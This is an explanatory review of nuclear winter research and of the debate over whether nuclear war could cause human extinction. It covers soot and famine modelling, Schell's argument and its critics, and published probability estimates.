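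Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included winds and the warmth of the oceans. They reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that summer temperatures on the northern continents would drop by about 5 to 15°C, mostly for weeks or months, making conditions closer to autumn than to winter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recounts how the argument stayed fierce for the rest of the decade. The argument mostly lapsed after the Cold War.

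The climate models of the 1980s could not track smoke for years as it rose through the stratosphere. In 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov tracked it with a NASA climate model that had a full ocean and reached 80 kilometres up. They put 150 Tg of soot into the model's upper troposphere and simulated ten years. The world cooled by 7 to 8°C on average, compared with about 5°C in the last ice age, and was still 4°C colder after a decade. Summer temperatures fell by more than 20°C over much of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia, and rain and snow worldwide fell by 45 per cent. With 50 Tg, the effects were about half as large and lasted about as long.

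Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a finer model that let the soot particles grow and tracked the chemistry of the stratosphere. The soot cleared faster, but the cooling in the first few years was larger, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer. The old finding of a mild nuclear autumn therefore no longer holds for this much soot. Both groups assumed the 150 Tg, so their agreement is good evidence of what that much soot would do to the climate but does not show that a war would produce it.

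### Crops and hunger

The food supply would fail long before people froze. Sagan cited an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, even if every farm, road and tractor survived.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used climate simulations for six amounts of soot to model harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and catches from ocean fisheries. They then estimated how many people each country could feed. The five smaller amounts of soot would come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from a war between the United States and Russia.

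| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that international trade stops and that people have eaten all stored food by the second year. They also assume that half the crops now fed to livestock go to people instead. In the calculation, each country gives a full ration to as many people as it can, and everyone else dies.

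The deaths at the top of the table depend mostly on the assumption that trade stops. With 5 Tg of soot, the world's harvest falls by only about 7 per cent over the first five years, so most of those 255 million people would probably live if countries kept selling each other grain. With 150 Tg, the harvest falls by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years, and neither trade nor fishing could make up for that. Kim Scherrer and colleagues found in 2020 that the same war would cut the world's fish catch by about 29 per cent, and fish supplies only a small part of what people eat. Fishing harder would raise the catch for a year or two before it collapsed.

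Xia and colleagues also left out shortages of fuel, fertiliser and machinery, as well as damage from fallout and ultraviolet light, all of which would make hunger worse. They left out most of what farmers might do in response, such as planting different crops, which could reduce it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined one such response by working out which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand at several levels of soot. It makes equally harsh assumptions about trade, allowing none even between New Zealand and Australia, and ignores the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export.

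The estimate of five billion deaths therefore assumes a particular war, a particular amount of soot and a world that adapts very little. It is still the most important number in the subject since Schell wrote, because most of the dead would be in countries that no bomb had hit. Schell had looked for an effect that would reach those countries and settled on ultraviolet light, but smoke is a much better candidate.

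### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The main challenge came from Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2018, when Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the India-Pakistan war of 100 small bombs from the fireball onwards, instead of starting with soot already high in the air. They modelled the burning city on a suburb of Atlanta. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would remove it. The effect on global temperature was small, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter. When the team put 5 Tg directly into the upper troposphere, the cooling was similar to what Robock's group had found.

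Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated suburb held far less fuel than a dense city in India or Pakistan, and that the wind was too strong for a firestorm to form. They also objected that the run ended too early and that the fire model used dry air. In a real plume, water vapour condenses and gives off heat, which drives the smoke higher. The Los Alamos team did further runs with more fuel and stood by its conclusion. The critics seem to have been right about the water vapour. In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that firestorm plumes reach the stratosphere only with the help of heat from condensation.

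Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory modelled the same war in 2020 and got results in between. The smoke stayed low and the climate hardly changed when there was little fuel per square metre, but with plenty of fuel the smoke reached the stratosphere and cooled the earth. Even then, sunlight recovered in about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in some other models.

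Past fires give only limited evidence of how smoke from a nuclear war would behave. In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might ruin harvests across South Asia. The smoke blackened the sky over the Gulf but stayed in the lower atmosphere, and the harvests were fine. Sagan was wrong about how high that smoke would rise, but hundreds of separate well fires are a poor guide to a whole city burning at once.

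The groups agree fairly well that a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would darken and cool the earth substantially, and on roughly how much. They disagree somewhat about how long the effect would last. The serious disputes are over how much fuel there is to burn, how much soot it would produce and how much of that soot would reach the stratosphere. The area burned also depends on which targets the attackers choose. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, presents Xia's death tolls alongside the Los Alamos results and treats the disagreement as unresolved.

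Both laboratories modelled only the small war. Their results don't automatically apply to a war between the United States and Russia, whose bombs would start much larger fires, which push smoke higher. But modern cities of concrete and glass may burn less completely than Hiroshima did, particularly where the blast buries the fuel under rubble.

### Where the research stands

The US Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and a National Academies committee published it in June 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* does not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It drew up four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did not estimate their consequences. Among the physical steps, it considered fires and their emissions the most uncertain, much as Knox had in 1984. It called the removal of soot by rain "a major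 unknown", and warned that historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety have changed. It mainly recommended that different groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

The committee's scenarios do cast doubt on the standard figure of 150 Tg, which is based on 4,400 warheads. That is more than all the world's nuclear powers now have deployed, and the committee thought a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 Tg, which by the arithmetic above would still block nearly two-thirds of the overhead sun. Based on Xia's results, that would leave somewhere between 2.5 and 5.3 billion people without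 food. The 70 Tg estimate is rough, because the warheads would produce more soot if they went to the densest cities first and less if many went to silos and remote bases.

A second review is under way at the United Nations, which last did a study of this kind in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, farming, health and the world economy. Its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says the panel has an "extremely tight budget".

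Researchers keep returning to the same few simulations. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, held a *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), where participants again heard that large amounts of soot could cool the world by more than the last ice age did. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses the older simulations of 5 and 150 Tg of soot to estimate deaths from skin cancer.

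## From mass death to extinction: does the inference hold?

Even the highest famine estimate, 5.3 billion people without food, leaves more than a billion alive. Nobody has shown that any single effect of a nuclear war would kill everyone, and Schell did not claim to have. His argument from mass death to extinction relies as much on gaps in scientists' knowledge as on their findings.

### Schell's argument

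The argument takes up the last twenty pages or so of the essay. In outline, Schell reasoned as follows:

1. The known global effects of a full-scale nuclear war, above all ozone loss, are grave.
2. These effects would act on one another in ways that nobody can calculate. Harm to insects damages the plants they pollinate, which harms the insects again, and so on with no foreseeable end.
3. The list of known effects is probably incomplete. Fallout, the electromagnetic pulse and ozone loss each took scientists by surprise.
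4. No experiment can settle the matter, because there is only one earth to experiment on.
5. So a full-scale nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind".

Schell compared predicting the earth's response to working out the whole of medicine from one patient. He added that an experiment to find the lethal number of megatons would kill the experimenters. He is right, but he overstates the difficulty a little, because volcanoes, asteroid impacts and forest fires have all put dust or smoke into the upper air, and researchers can check their climate models against those events.

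Schell claimed only that nuclear war could cause human extinction. He wrote that calling extinction a certainty "would, of course, be a misrepresentation", and so would ruling it out. He noted that the war might never happen, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the living world might withstand even extreme effects. He called these substantial reasons for thinking that humanity would survive, "or even that extinction in a holocaust is unlikely".

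Extinction therefore requires all four of these things to go wrong, which makes it less probable than any one of them. It also requires the ecological breakdown to kill every group of survivors. This final step is the weakest part of Schell's case. He mentions it but says almost nothing about how it would happen.

Schell's evidence supports the claim that nobody can rule out extinction, but not the stronger claims that its probability is substantial (one in ten, say) or that it is more likely than not. Not knowing how the effects would interact widens the range of possible outcomes, but it is no reason to put much probability on the worst of them. Read literally, his conclusion is only that extinction can't be ruled out. Readers could easily take away one of the stronger claims, though, because the disclaimers come after a long list of horrors.

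Schell then made a moral argument. Extinction would end all human purposes for ever, so he treated the loss as infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that people should act as though they knew a nuclear war would end the species. Van Munster and Sylvest (2021) report in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* that the political scientist Joseph Nye called this "a verbal sleight-of-hand". One problem is that it makes a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a trillion equally bad. Sagan instead used a finite figure, the 500 trillion people who might live over the next ten million years, so the size of the risk still matters. Neither argument changes the physical probability of extinction.

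### What the Academy concluded about survival

The 1975 Academy report reached the public with a much more optimistic message than Schell's. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, wrote in his covering letter that the principal question was whether the biosphere and the human species would survive, and that the answer was yes. The press release was slightly more cautious, saying that mankind would "probably" survive.

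The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected in a 1975 issue of its newsletter, *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World*, that the letter publicized a conclusion the study had not really reached, and that no study could provide certainty about survival. Handler told the press that the letter was personal, but the Academy had bound it into the report, and FAS thought it was the only readable part.

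OTA's summary of the study is much closer to Schell's view. OTA wrote that a large nuclear war might do irreversible damage to the environment, but that scientists didn't understand the processes well enough to say how, so nobody could estimate the probability. Handler's "yes" may well be the right forecast, but he had no basis in the study for stating it so flatly.

Schell's argument from surprise had appeared seven years earlier in the same FAS newsletter, which opens with a short piece of fiction. In it, the Academy's study has turned out to be "a bit optimistic". Ten or twenty unexpected mechanisms have had disastrous consequences, and humanity is in irreversible decline.

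### Martin's case against extinction

Before the book came out, Martin had read the same sources as Schell and found nothing in them to make extinction more than a remote possibility. In his 1983 paper, Martin attributed the difference to Schell's handling of worst cases. Schell would introduce a worst case as a possibility, then later drop the qualifications and treat it as settled. He also assumed that every attack would cause a firestorm or a spreading fire, and that people would always have to stay sheltered for the longest time anyone had estimated.

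The charge is partly fair. Schell does present his closing list as "possible consequences". But he lists people collapsing after ten minutes in the sun without mentioning that this would take a 70 per cent loss of ozone, and the blinding of the world's animals without mentioning Urbach's threshold of about 50 per cent ozone loss.

Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, estimated that a war using most of the world's weapons would kill 400 to 450 million people directly. He later rounded this up to perhaps 500 million, and thought several hundred million more might die if farming or the economy collapsed. About 4 billion people would still be alive, most of them physically unharmed. He expected Africa, South America, India and Australasia to survive fairly well unless they were bombed, and some northern places upwind of the explosions, such as Ireland and Portugal, to escape heavy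 fallout. He wrote that nobody had demonstrated an effect that would kill more than a tiny fraction of the people far from the targets.

Martin's count of direct deaths is on the low side. Sagan cited a World Health Organization estimate of up to 1.1 billion direct deaths and about as many serious injuries, assuming that bombs would also fall outside the two alliances. Martin's point about people far from the targets was fair when he made it, but later famine models have overturned it. He knew of Crutzen and Birks's paper on smoke and expected the smoke to cause hunger in some regions.

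Martin applied the same scepticism to nuclear winter in May 1984, in the newsletter of the Australian group Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. He thought it might add several hundred million deaths but would probably not affect India much. He complained that nobody had studied obvious ways of coping, such as moving to the coast or eating grain instead of feeding it to cattle.

Barrie Pittock, who later led the 1986 review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, replied to Martin that September in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984). He pointed out that Schell had explicitly said extinction was not certain, which Martin never acknowledged. Pittock expected smoke to reach the tropics within weeks and bring months of frost. He also expected violent storms along the coasts and effects that would last for years. He asked where anyone would find enough grain to feed two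 billion people for a year or two.

Later models support Pittock on how far the smoke would spread and how long it would last, although the prediction of months of frost across the tropics now looks too strong. They do not show that everyone would die. The two men largely defended different claims. Martin denied that extinction had a substantial probability, while Pittock insisted that it was possible and that the possibility mattered.

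Pittock also cited a study in which Knox concluded that earlier fallout estimates were about five times too low. Attacks on nuclear power stations and fuel plants might raise long-term fallout another tenfold. Together, these corrections would raise the Academy's 4 rems to 200 rems, spread over decades. By the usual modern rule of thumb (a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per 100 rems), that dose would eventually kill about one person in ten, a terrible toll but not a threat to the species.

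### Nuclear winter and the argument from surprise

Schell's prediction of further surprises came true with nuclear winter, which is about as good a confirmation as an argument from ignorance can get.

Sagan wrote that overlooked effects had almost always tended "toward the worst". In his popular article *Nuclear winter*, he gave the example of the 1954 American test at Bikini. The bomb's yield was about double what its designers expected, the wind shifted at the last minute, and deadly fallout came down on Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away.

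Part of this pattern comes from how people count dangers. A newly discovered danger adds to the total because the earlier total left it out. Estimates of known dangers have moved in both directions. Expected ozone loss fell after 1975 and rose again once models included smoke, and predicted cooling went from severe to mild and back to severe.

The surprises also fall short of showing that nuclear war could kill everyone, as Schell's argument requires. The electromagnetic pulse kills hardly anyone directly, and fallout kills mainly downwind of the explosions. Nobody has shown that ozone loss would be deadly worldwide. Smoke could starve billions but leaves some countries able to feed themselves. Researchers might still discover something worse, but in the four decades since 1983 they have found no new effect as large as smoke. The argument from surprise gives good reason to expect more deaths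 than current models show, but much weaker reason to expect extinction.

Scientists had raised the possibility of extinction long before the smoke findings. Sagan opened his article with a 1947 remark by the physicist Edward Teller, who could imagine an atomic war that would "endanger the survival of man". After the smoke findings, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) wrote in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, published in Science alongside the first nuclear winter results, that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". The paper came out of a meeting of about forty biologists. Sagan quoted a fuller statement from the group, which said that there might eventually be no survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. For humans to go extinct, everyone in the Southern Hemisphere would have to die as well. Sagan expected it to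 be less cold and less dark there, and named Argentina, Australia and South Africa as places where farming might at first continue.

Unlike Schell, the biologists had a worked-out mechanism, but they too claimed only that nobody could rule out extinction. They also relied on the cooling predicted by the first, one-dimensional model.

Schell took up nuclear winter in his next book, *The Abolition* (1984), but did not use it to argue that extinction was now probable. According to van Munster and Sylvest, he thought that what mattered for citizens was a general sense that a nuclear war could throw the whole living world into disorder, rather than any particular estimate. Most critics of nuclear winter at the time accepted that there would be mass death and starvation but thought humanity would survive.

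### What extinction would require

To end the species, a war would have to destroy every group of people large enough to recover. If one person in a million survived, about 8,000 people would remain, but if they were scattered over five continents, they would not form a single population.

Nobody knows how many survivors humanity would need to recover. The ecologist Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled published estimates for 212 species in 2007 and found that a population typically needs about 4,200 individuals for good long-term prospects. Some human populations have grown from far fewer. Genetic studies suggest that the Polynesians who settled New Zealand included somewhere between 50 and 200 women, and by the time James Cook arrived in 1769 their descendants numbered around 100,000. Those settlers were skilled at fishing and gardening, however, and a few hundred people without those skills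 would probably do worse in a nuclear winter.

New Zealand is also one of the most likely refuges. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks there, compared island countries by how much food each would still produce in a severe nuclear winter, and by other things it would need to keep functioning. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. In 2023 Wilson and colleagues calculated that New Zealand's food exports contain nearly four times as much energy as its people eat. Even if production fell by 61 per cent, the worst case they considered, what remained of those exports would be enough to feed the whole population one and a half times over.

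A refuge would face difficulties besides food. New Zealand imports its fuel, most of its medicines and many of its spare parts, and Boyd and Wilson warned that its society could break down quickly without them. Refugees might also arrive in large numbers. But a refuge's society can collapse without everyone in it dying. A country can lose its electricity, its government and most of its people and still have thousands of survivors who fish and grow potatoes.

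Schell thought the war itself could reach the refuges. He imagined the leaders of two ruined superpowers attacking Australia, South Africa or Nigeria so that no surviving country friendly to the enemy could dominate what was left of the world. This is possible, and Australia has American bases that might be targets anyway. But extinction would require someone to keep attacking until no viable group remained in Tasmania, Patagonia or the Pacific islands, and it is hard to see why anyone would. A slower extinction seems more plausible, in which small groups survive the first years but then die out one by one from disease, bad harvests or fighting. This cannot be ruled out, but nobody has modelled it well enough to say how likely it is.

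### Estimates of the probability

Several people have put numbers on the risk. These are judgements, not the output of any physical model, and they answer different questions.

Luke Oman, one of the climate scientists behind the 2007 nuclear winter simulations, gave his estimate of the extinction risk to the researcher Carl Shulman in an interview, *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012). He assumed that a war had already put 150 Tg of soot into the air. His closest comparison was the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 70,000 years ago, which people survived. That comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because people can only look back on eruptions that their ancestors survived. He expected the smallest effects in places such as New Zealand.

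In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimate includes the chance that a war happens. He also counts a permanent collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, argued over their forecasts for months. The institute, which published the results in 2023, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024) combined forecasts of how many warheads a war would use with published estimates of soot and famine, and its result is far lower than the others.

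| Source | Outcome | Assumes war has happened? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | No survivors after 150 Tg of soot | Yes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | No | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | No | 0.074% (1 in 1,350) |
| Tournament, nuclear specialists | Extinction by 2100 | No | 0.55% (1 in 180) |
| Grilo | Extinction in any one year | No | About 6 in a trillion |

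To compare Oman's figure with the rest, one has to multiply it by the chance of war. The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent. With Oman's higher figure, that gives 0.04 × 0.0001 = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000. The superforecasters' own estimate of extinction is about 185 times higher. Since the chance of war is the same in both cases, the whole gap comes from what happens afterwards: 0.00074 ÷ 0.04 is 0.0185, so they seem to have thought that such a war would carry a risk of extinction of nearly 2 per cent. For the nuclear specialists, who put the chance of such a war at 8 per cent, the same division gives about 7 per cent. (Dividing one median forecast by another is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

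Oman's figure is one scientist's guess about one mechanism, and it leaves out fallout, disease and war among the survivors. The tournament's forecasters could allow for all of these, but their figures may be too high because people are poor at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The evidence on refuges suggests that the risk of extinction from a war with today's weapons is well below 2 per cent. Grilo's figure seems too low, since the chance that the models have missed something important is surely larger than a few in a trillion.

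In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence, with nuclear war as one possible route. They gave no probability, but judged that even setting off every existing warhead would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out, and because the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

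All these estimates depend on the weapons that exist. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agreed that current arsenals were very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warned that a new arms race could raise the risk much higher. The United States spent about a tenth of its national income on its military at the height of the Cold War and spends about a thirtieth now, so the world could afford far more warheads than it has ever had. The weapons could also be of a different kind. Pittock pointed out that the bombs in *On the Beach* were coated with cobalt to make their fallout worse.
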